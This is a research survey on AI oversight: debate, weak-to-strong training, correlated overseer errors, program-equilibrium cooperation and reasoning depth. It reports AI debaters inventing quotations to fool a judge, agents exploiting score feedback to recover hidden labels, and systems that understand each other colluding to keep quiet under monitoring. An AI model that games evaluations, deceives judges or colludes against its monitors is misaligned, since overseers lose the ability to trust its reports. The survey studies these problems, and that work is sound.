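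Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, but letting the solver rebut the critic restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, or with very weak judges, though they added almost nothing to the single verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

The debates were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work and used capital letters for emphasis. In early trials without a word limit, the critic almost always won by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the debaters.

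### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak supervisor can also label examples for the stronger model to learn from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels can become better than its teacher.

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the teacher, and it then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
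2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what the student could have achieved.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the model from step 3. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 55% has a PGR of about −0.17.

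The student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities the task requires. For example, a large model that already understands film reviews could learn from a few thousand imperfect labels that the task is to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. But a student that learned to predict the labels perfectly would reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes, and its PGR would be 0.

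Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose original training compute differed by up to a factor of about ten million. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the gap between teacher and student was small. The worst results came from predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task used in training ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task.

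Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap between teacher and student. In chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, also helped. Neither method worked in every setting, and the series of models did not improve results on chatbot preferences.

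Supervising the students in these experiments may have been easier than supervising a superhuman model. The students were trained on a lot of human writing, which contains human-level answers to most of the test questions. A superhuman model may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it might learn to give the answers its supervisors would give. The teachers' mistakes here were fairly hard for the students to copy, and on the language tasks the larger students copied fewer of them.

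### Weak-to-strong training since 2023

Work in 2025 mostly clarified the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size. A student can end up worse than its teacher when it learns from examples that differ from the teacher's training data, as happened with 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). An overseer of a superhuman model would face this problem constantly, because she would need the model for difficult new cases.

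*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker teacher. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two people first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

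One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and programming tests, while another worked only on mathematics. A third had reached 0.78 on the small models, but in Anthropic's production system it improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which was within noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

The score of 0.97 also depended on help that a real overseer would lack. The student trained without correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, which was calculated from those labels. They used this feedback to choose between methods. Some also exploited it to find correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The study shows that AI agents can rapidly improve weak-to-strong training when correct labels are available for scoring, but not how to choose a method without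 them.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A supervisor closely related to the model it supervises may have the same blind spots, even if the small gap in ability between them makes supervision easier. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are and whether this similarity affects oversight.

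Their measure builds on an older one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

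Researchers had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Having a different model judge the answers, instead of the model that wrote them, therefore removes only part of the bias.

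Across 12 teacher–student pairs and 15 tasks, students also improved more when taught by a model whose mistakes differed from their own. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, their students 82.5%, and the same large models trained on correct labels 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. That calculation treats 86.3% as the ceiling, but a student that perfectly combined the teacher's knowledge with that of the model trained on correct labels would have scored 89.2%, because the teachers got some things right that those models got wrong.

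These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues had no way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. The results still suggest that an overseer should be about as capable as the supervised model but make different mistakes. Such overseers may become harder to find, because among 130 models from various developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the chance agreement that comes with high accuracy.

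Adding more overseers with the same blind spots is unlikely to help. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, their average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change too small to be statistically significant. Panels of seven drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from using different models.

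## When agents that rely on proofs cooperate despite different assumptions

An overseer does better when its mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises, but differences may hurt agents that have to act together. The program-game version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good way to test this, because a researcher can change one axiom in one program and work out exactly what both programs will do. As before, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

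*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, a brittle program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Logicians encode programs as numbers to reason about them, and there are many ways to do so. If two players use different encodings, their CliqueBots defect on each other, even though both follow the same rule and can prove the same things. This happens because CliqueBot checks only how its opponent is written and ignores what it will do.

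### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it can seem that neither could go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them answered correctly at first. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

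1. If PA proves A, then B is true, because FairBot 2 is looking for exactly that proof. Likewise, if PA proves B, then A is true.
2. So if PA proves both A and B, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" yields a proof of each part.
4. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. PA can prove line 4 just by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".

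Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't need nested claims such as "I can prove that you can prove that I can prove".

A FairBot could not do better by finding its proof and then defecting, even though its output can no longer affect its opponent's choice by that point. A program that did this would have different code, and the opponent would have read that code and found no proof of cooperation. As Critch points out, no program of any kind can defect on a FairBot that cooperates with it, as long as the FairBot's proofs are sound.

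### Incompatible axioms

The two FairBots don't need to use the same formal system to cooperate. Suppose one reasons in PA+1, Barasz and colleagues' name for the system made of PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The FairBots still cooperate, even though their systems contradict each other and neither can prove everything the other can.

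The proof is nearly the same as before. Both systems contain all of PA's axioms, so a PA proof of "A and B" is also a proof in each of them, and both FairBots will find it. Line 4 therefore still holds, and Löb's theorem gives the same result. More generally, Barasz and colleagues require a common system in which Löb's argument works. Both players' systems must prove everything the common system proves, and the common system must be able to prove that they do. The players' other assumptions don't affect the argument.

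This pair is a counterexample to the strict form of the coordination thesis, which says that two agents who differ in one axiom always fail to coordinate. Differences in axioms may still cause harm in other cases.

PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the extra axiom. But the axiom is false, and an opponent can exploit that by submitting a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates only if it finds one. The search never ends, and the rules of the game can count a program that never answers as defecting. The FairBot uses its extra axiom to prove that the search will succeed and that its opponent will therefore cooperate. It cooperates and gets 0 points, while the opponent gets 4.

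The trick works only if the search is endless. If the opponent searched only proofs of up to a million characters and then defected, PA could prove that it defects by checking every string up to that length. FairBot's system contains PA and is consistent, so it couldn't also prove that the opponent cooperates, and both would defect. More generally, a consistent system that contains PA never proves a falsehood about the output of a program that finishes. Against opponents that never finish, FairBot's protection depends on its system being sound, which the system cannot prove about itself.

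Adding a true condition to an agent can damage cooperation more than giving it a false axiom. Consider an agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates and, in addition, PA is consistent. This is the simplest of the agents that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. No program could check the extra condition in a finite time, but their agents are formulas of arithmetic, which can include it. Although the condition is true, proving that this agent will cooperate now requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. An ordinary FairBot therefore defects on it, and so does an exact copy of the agent. A FairBot that reasons in PA+1, a stronger system that includes the consistency of PA as an axiom, does achieve mutual cooperation with it.

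Later members of the family require the consistency of stronger and stronger systems. Barasz and colleagues report, without giving the proof, that any agent of the kind they study that defects against a program that always defects will fail to cooperate with any member beyond some point in the family.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it an extra point at no risk. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They give the facetious example of a person with a cold, who feels no obligation to spread the virus in return for its "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse.

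Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The table shows how many points the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
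| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts against DefectBot because FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it can't tell them apart by how they treat it. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent which considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

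PrudentBot needs the stronger system for the test involving DefectBot because that test depends on a proof search failing. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PrudentBot must therefore assume that PA is consistent to conclude that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. With PA alone, PrudentBot would not find the proof and would defect against FairBot and its own copies.

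FairBot can still predict PrudentBot without this assumption, because it only has to confirm in PA that a proof from PA+1's axioms exists, and it can do so without accepting those axioms. Designers can also run the DefectBot test in a much stronger system than PA+1. PrudentBot then cooperates with more opponents and is no easier to exploit, because it still requires a PA proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.

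### Proof and simulation together

Some programs predict an opponent by running its code instead of proving anything. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two such programs meet with ε at 5%, the chain of nested simulations is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice.

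The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, although their designs are quite different. Oesterheld proves this by first noting that the proof-based program cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded one does. The grounded program in turn cooperates if the proof-based one does, either by chance or by copying it. So if the grounded program provably cooperates, then it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies again.

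The full theorem covers FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so will my opponent". Any two of them cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The theorem requires ε to be at most 2/3. Above 2/3, the grounded program cooperates so often by chance that always defecting against it would earn more than 3 points on average.

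PrudentBot needs a small change to join this group. The grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance, so nobody can prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's PrudentBot requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The theorem holds exactly when θ is at most 1 − ε.

When ε is 5%, the grounded program defects against DefectBot exactly 95% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires at least 95% defection against DefectBot cooperates with the grounded program, and both earn 3 points. If PrudentBot requires 96%, it always defects, and the grounded program also defects except when it cooperates by chance. PrudentBot then averages 1.15 points and the grounded program 0.95. A difference of one percentage point in the threshold can prevent cooperation, but a player who knows ε can avoid this by choosing a lower threshold.

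Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) reply in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that proof search can be more efficient if it starts with statements that would resolve the circularity.

### When the search has a limit

FairBot as described so far may search forever, so nobody could run it. Critch's version has a parameter k and considers only proofs of up to k characters. Showing that two such agents cooperate requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Roughly, suppose a system can prove, for every k, that a statement about k is true if the statement has a proof of up to k characters. Then the statement is true for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with the same sufficiently large limit therefore cooperate.

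Critch also proves that programs with unequal search limits cooperate with each other, provided both limits exceed a certain threshold and each program may search a little further when its opponent's code is longer. Above that threshold, a player that can search a million times further than its opponent still cooperates with it, so a gap in computing resources does not by itself prevent cooperation.

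Two FairBots fail to cooperate when one's limit on proof length is too low. Suppose one can read proofs of up to 10 characters and the other proofs of up to 10^100. Ten characters are too few for any relevant proof, so the first FairBot defects. The second then can't prove that the first cooperates, because that is false and a sound system has no proofs of false statements. It defects too, and each gets 1 point. Only a higher limit for the weaker player would change this outcome. The weaker player might be able to check a proof that it could never have found, but FairBot's rule gives the stronger player no way to hand one over.

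Nobody knows how high the threshold is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have proved the cooperation result in Lean for a specific formal system, but their proof shows only that a threshold exists. They prove what the programs would do instead of running the searches, which would take far too long because even an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10^100 strings of 100 characters.

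### What to do when no proof turns up

FairBot's limit on proof length can prevent it from cooperating, but never lets an opponent exploit it, because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Against DefectBot, a CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters finds no proof, cooperates and gets 0 points. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

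Two CUPODs with large proof-search limits defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. The Löbian argument works for defection as well as cooperation, so each CUPOD finds a proof that the other will defect. The same kind of argument leads two FairBots to cooperate, even though each defects by default.

Duclaux and colleagues solved, for their system, the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot defects. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns a proof that CUPOD cooperates into a proof that FairBot defects, and vice versa, so if both programs have the same limit on proof length, their searches either both succeed or both fail.

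If both proof searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This is impossible, because FairBot would have proved something false. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs have the same axioms and the same limit and differ only in what they do without a proof, yet FairBot gets 4 points and CUPOD gets 0.

### PrudentBot with a limit

Barasz and colleagues expected each of their agents to have a bounded version that behaves like the original. Critch, Dennis and Russell were less sure, and later work supports their caution. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

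The difficulty again comes from proving that a search fails. A bounded PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof of k characters or fewer that DefectBot cooperates. This is true and could be proved by checking every candidate, but that proof might be much longer than k characters. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids the problem by moving to PA+1, but the bounded version can only use proofs up to a fixed length.

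Whether the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and its own copies depends on how many characters a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of up to n characters. If about n characters are enough, PrudentBot may find the proofs it needs and cooperate; otherwise, it defects. Duclaux and colleagues give both players, and both of PrudentBot's tests, the same limit on proof length. A longer limit for the DefectBot test would be the natural substitute for PA+1, but their results don't cover it.

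### Reading only part of the code

Real agents rarely see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over what their opponent might be. They measure transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Each program also has a level of caution, and it cooperates only if it assigns at least that much probability to opponents it would cooperate with.

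In simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including FairBot and CUPOD, the more successful kinds spread. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, a transparency of 0.47 produced only equilibria of mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

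These results assume that bounded searches cannot prove each other's failure within the same limit. If they can, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The simulations also give every program the same level of caution, so they don't show what happens when a cautious program interacts with a less cautious one.

Cooperation between such programs can be bad for people. Debate and monitoring rely on one AI system exposing another's faults, but two systems that understand each other well might agree to keep quiet instead. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their model as this kind of collusion, and suggest that designers control how much AI systems can learn about one another.

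### Language models that read code

Language models can read an opponent's program and predict what it will do without a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they had also replaced every other name with a random string. Some models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step, including Mistral Small, which went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Current models would probably do better, but even an error rate of a few percent would remove FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. The task was also easier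 than FairBot's in one respect, because when the opponent always cooperates, there is no circular question of what each program can prove about the other.

In another experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. It rewrote them over ten stages, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. The researchers told some players to maximise their own score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped.

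At first, many of the programs inspected their opponent's code while playing, but this soon became less common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs got simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The model still responded to its opponent's code when it rewrote its own program. A GPT-4o judge found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of the later rewrites. Deceptive players took only a few points from non-deceptive ones. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, populations of either type were stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, players that simply maximised their score took over the population.

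In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to train agents. A language model reads the other agents' code and repeatedly revises its own, using feedback from scores and tests that the code runs properly. This method worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid.

The Kimi K2 experiment is weak evidence about the coordination thesis. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without anyone reading code, so the results don't show how much reading the code helped. All the players also ran on the same model, so they differed in their instructions but not in their reasoning power.

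## When agents reason to different depths about each other

FairBot reads its opponent's code. An agent that can't do this has to guess how the other will think, and two agents may reason about each other to different depths. More depth is not always an advantage, because in some tasks two agents of equal depth fail where an unequal pair succeeds.

### Two models of limited depth

Game theorists have two main models of how players reason to different depths about each other. In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random or takes whatever option stands out. Each player above level 0 assumes that her opponents think exactly one step less than she does, and makes the best reply to them.

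Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this last assumption. In their model, a player of order k expects to meet a mixture of all the lower orders, in the proportions in which they really occur. Her mistake is to think that nobody else reasons as far as she does. The true share of players at order k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

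where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are of order 0, 33% of order 1, 25% of order 2, and 19% go further. A player of order 2 leaves out everyone at her own order or above, so she expects 40% of the others to be of order 0 and 60% to be of order 1.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Both models make clear predictions about a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

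A player of limited depth stops reasoning earlier. A player of order 1 expects the others to guess randomly, with an average of 50, and so guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. In the level-k model, each further step multiplies the guess by two thirds. The table compares these guesses with those of the cognitive-hierarchy model when τ is 1.5. The calculations leave out each player's own small effect on the average.

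| Order | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

As players reason more deeply, the level-k guesses approach 0, while the cognitive-hierarchy guesses settle at about 22. That guess would win in a cognitive-hierarchy population because it is two thirds of the average. Deeper players have more accurate beliefs about the others in the cognitive-hierarchy model but eventually have less accurate ones in the level-k model, because few people think nine or ten steps ahead.

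In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond. The best guess would have been about 25. A player who stopped at the second step, 22.2, would have come close. One who took a third step would have missed by about 10, and one who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would have missed by about 25.

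Counting steps requires an assumption about where people start. Someone who started at 100 instead of 50 would reach 67, 44, 30 and 20, so the same guess would count as more steps. Nagel tested this alternative by also running the game with other multipliers, and found that starting at 50 explained the guesses better.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The median guess in the two-thirds sessions fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Most of the fall came from a lower starting point rather than deeper reasoning. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. Nagel's explanation is that players noticed whether their last guess had been too high or too low and corrected for it.

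Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 versions of the game and found typical values of τ between 1.3 and 1.6. They recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose estimate because it also fits many other games. Estimates varied widely between groups. Chief executives guessed 37.9 on average, which implies one step of reasoning, while game theorists guessed 19.1, which implies 3.7 steps. In a version of the game with a different equilibrium, quadrupling the prize roughly doubled the estimated number of steps.

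### What a player can do and what she expects of others

In a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average, a guess of 22 can come from a person who can think only two steps ahead or from a game theorist who knows the equilibrium but expects everyone else to say 33. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) separates these two cases with a model in which each player has a cognitive bound, the largest number of steps she can work out in a given game. She keeps thinking as long as the next step seems worth the effort, so the bound rises with her ability and the stakes. How she plays then depends on how many steps she expects her opponent to take.

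The experiments use a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets at least 20 extra tokens, and players who tie get 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player says 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps lead to 18, and so on. A player who understands five steps should still say 17 if she thinks her opponent will say 18.

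If a player faces someone she considers a deeper thinker, the limit of her own reasoning determines her choice, because she can't respond to reasoning she hasn't followed. If she considers her opponent shallower, she stops one step beyond him, even if she could go further. His opinion of her ability also matters, because he may adjust his number to it.

To test this, Alaoui and Penta sorted students by their field of study or by their score on a test, and told them which group their opponent came from. The students reasoned more deeply when the stakes were higher and when they had reason to think their opponent was more sophisticated.

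*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) adds a way to tell whether a player's own bound or her belief about her opponent limits how far she reasons. A student plays, receives a lesson on the logic of the game, and plays again against people who have had no lesson. If she stopped at three steps only because she expected her opponent to take two, the lesson gives her no reason to change, so if she now goes further, she had not understood the later steps before. The bound limited a large fraction of students when they played against people they considered more sophisticated.

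A player's choices reveal the minimum depth at which she can reason, but not the maximum. Two equally able agents can play at different orders of reasoning because they hold different beliefs about each other, so a difference in their play does not establish a difference in ability.

### When one more step changes the outcome

In the guessing game, a player who is one step off loses a little accuracy. In other games, one step reverses her choice.

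Two cars approach each other on a narrow road with a river on one side (A) and a hill on the other (B). The drivers pass safely if they swerve to different sides and collide if they pick the same one. Suppose that a driver who doesn't think about the other swerves to A, and that both drivers know this.

- Order 0 picks A.
- Order 1 expects the other driver to pick A, so she picks B.
- Order 2 expects the other driver to pick B, so she picks A.
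- Order 3 expects A again, so she picks B.

Drivers of even order pick A and drivers of odd order pick B, so two drivers collide whenever their orders are both even or both odd. Two drivers of order 1 collide, and so do two of order 20, but a driver of order 0 safely passes one of order 5. The driver of order 5 wrongly assumes the other is of order 4, but she is safe because drivers of orders 0 and 4 make the same choice.

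Now suppose that both drivers must pick the same side, perhaps because they want to park next to each other. An order-0 driver again picks A. An order-1 driver expects this and also picks A, as does every higher-order driver, so depth of reasoning makes no difference when the drivers share a starting point.

The two cases differ in whether the starting choices form a Nash equilibrium. If they do, as Alaoui and Penta point out, every further step of reasoning confirms them. If they don't, the reasoning may cycle, and a player's choice then depends on where she stops. The labels on the options can therefore matter. If each driver's habit is to swerve to her own left, the two end up on opposite sides of the road however deeply each reasons. If their habit is to swerve towards the river, they end up on opposite sides only when one reasons to an odd depth and the other to an even depth.

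Depth can also make no difference in a game with a safe option. In the stag hunt, each of two players can join a venture that pays 1 if both join and 0 to anyone who joins alone, or take a sure payment of x. A player of order 1 faces a partner who joins half the time, so she joins if x is below ½. Camerer and colleagues show that every higher order does the same. When x is 0.6, they all settle for 0.6, although each could have had 1, and no amount of extra thought of this kind gets them out. (Depth matters in a different way when the players are unsure what the other has heard, as in the electronic mail game.)

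*Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2018) extends this comparison. It confirms that players of all orders above 0 act alike in the stag hunt, whatever mixture of lower orders each player expects. In the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, a player's choice depends on their order and the payoffs, and the pattern gets more complicated at higher orders.

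### How far the odd-even rule can be trusted

The strict alternation comes from the level-k assumption that the other driver is exactly one order lower. In the cognitive-hierarchy model with τ at 1.5, a driver of order 2 expects 40% of drivers to pick side A and 60% to pick side B, so she still picks A. A driver of order 3 expects 59% to pick A, so she picks B. But a driver of order 4 expects 51% to pick A, so she also picks B. Drivers of orders 3 and 4 then collide, although they are one order apart. If τ is below 1, the alternation already breaks at order 2.

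Camerer and colleagues see this kind of alternation as a weakness of the level-k model. In a game where firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size, the model predicts that agents of odd and even orders will make opposite choices at every level of demand. The researchers consider this implausible, and in experiments the number of entrants rises fairly smoothly with demand. The odd-even rule is therefore most credible when nearly everyone is of order 0, 1 or 2, or when a designer has fixed the agents' orders.

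Neither model lets a player consider that the other might be just like her. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, add this possibility. Their players believe that the opponent is naive with probability λ and otherwise reasons as they do. They illustrate it with the hawk-dove game:

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 30, 30 | 20, 70 |
| **Hawk** | 70, 20 | 0, 0 |

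In the level-k model, a player of order 1 plays Hawk against an opponent assumed to move at random, a player of order 2 plays Dove, and a player of order 3 plays Hawk. Two players of order 1 therefore both play Hawk and get 0. In Levin and Zhang's model, two equally sophisticated players can take opposite roles if λ is below two thirds, because a player who expects Hawk then prefers Dove. But the model does not determine who takes which role, so the players still need something to tell them apart.

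A known difference in ability can help agents coordinate. Suppose Ann can reason five steps and Bob two, and both know that she is the deeper thinker. When they meet on the narrow road, Bob reasons as far as he can and picks A at order 2. Ann reasons one step further and picks B. Alaoui and Penta report a general result that unequal ability helps players coordinate as long as they agree about who is more sophisticated. But if Ann underestimates Bob by even one step, and thinks he stops after one, she plays at order 2, also picks A, and they collide.

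The deeper thinker can get the worse deal. In the hawk-dove game, a player of order 1 gets 70 points against a player of order 2, who gets 20. The order-2 player correctly predicts the other's move, and its best response is to give way. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) also finds that greater sophistication can hurt the player who has it in some coordination games, and its laboratory experiment supports the model behind this result.

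### Language models with fixed orders

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* tests the odd-even pattern on agents that all run on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers fixed each agent's order by having it predict its partner's move and then choose its own move to fit the prediction. An order-2 agent, for example, makes its prediction by simulating an order-1 partner, which in turn simulates an order-0 agent.

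In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points in a round if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75 points each. Every game starts with the agents on the same option, because agents that coordinate by luck in the first round tend to stay coordinated. In one version, each agent sees only its partner's last choice. In the other, it sees how often its partner has chosen each option.

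The other three tasks were two grid games and Overcooked. In both grid games, each agent has to reach its own goal square without blocking the other. The second game has a passage so narrow that one agent has to step away from its goal to let the other through. In Overcooked, the agents cook and deliver onion soup in a small kitchen with a symmetrical layout. The researchers ran each pairing 30 times. The table gives average points for the matrix game and average steps for the other tasks. An unfinished run counts as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in Overcooked. For unequal pairs, the figures are averages over both ways of assigning the agents to positions.

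| Orders | Matrix game, last choice | Matrix game, counts | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| **0 and 1** | **75** | **75** | **6.0** | **7.6** | **44.0** |
| **1 and 2** | **75** | **75** | **6.0** | **7.5** | **50.0** |

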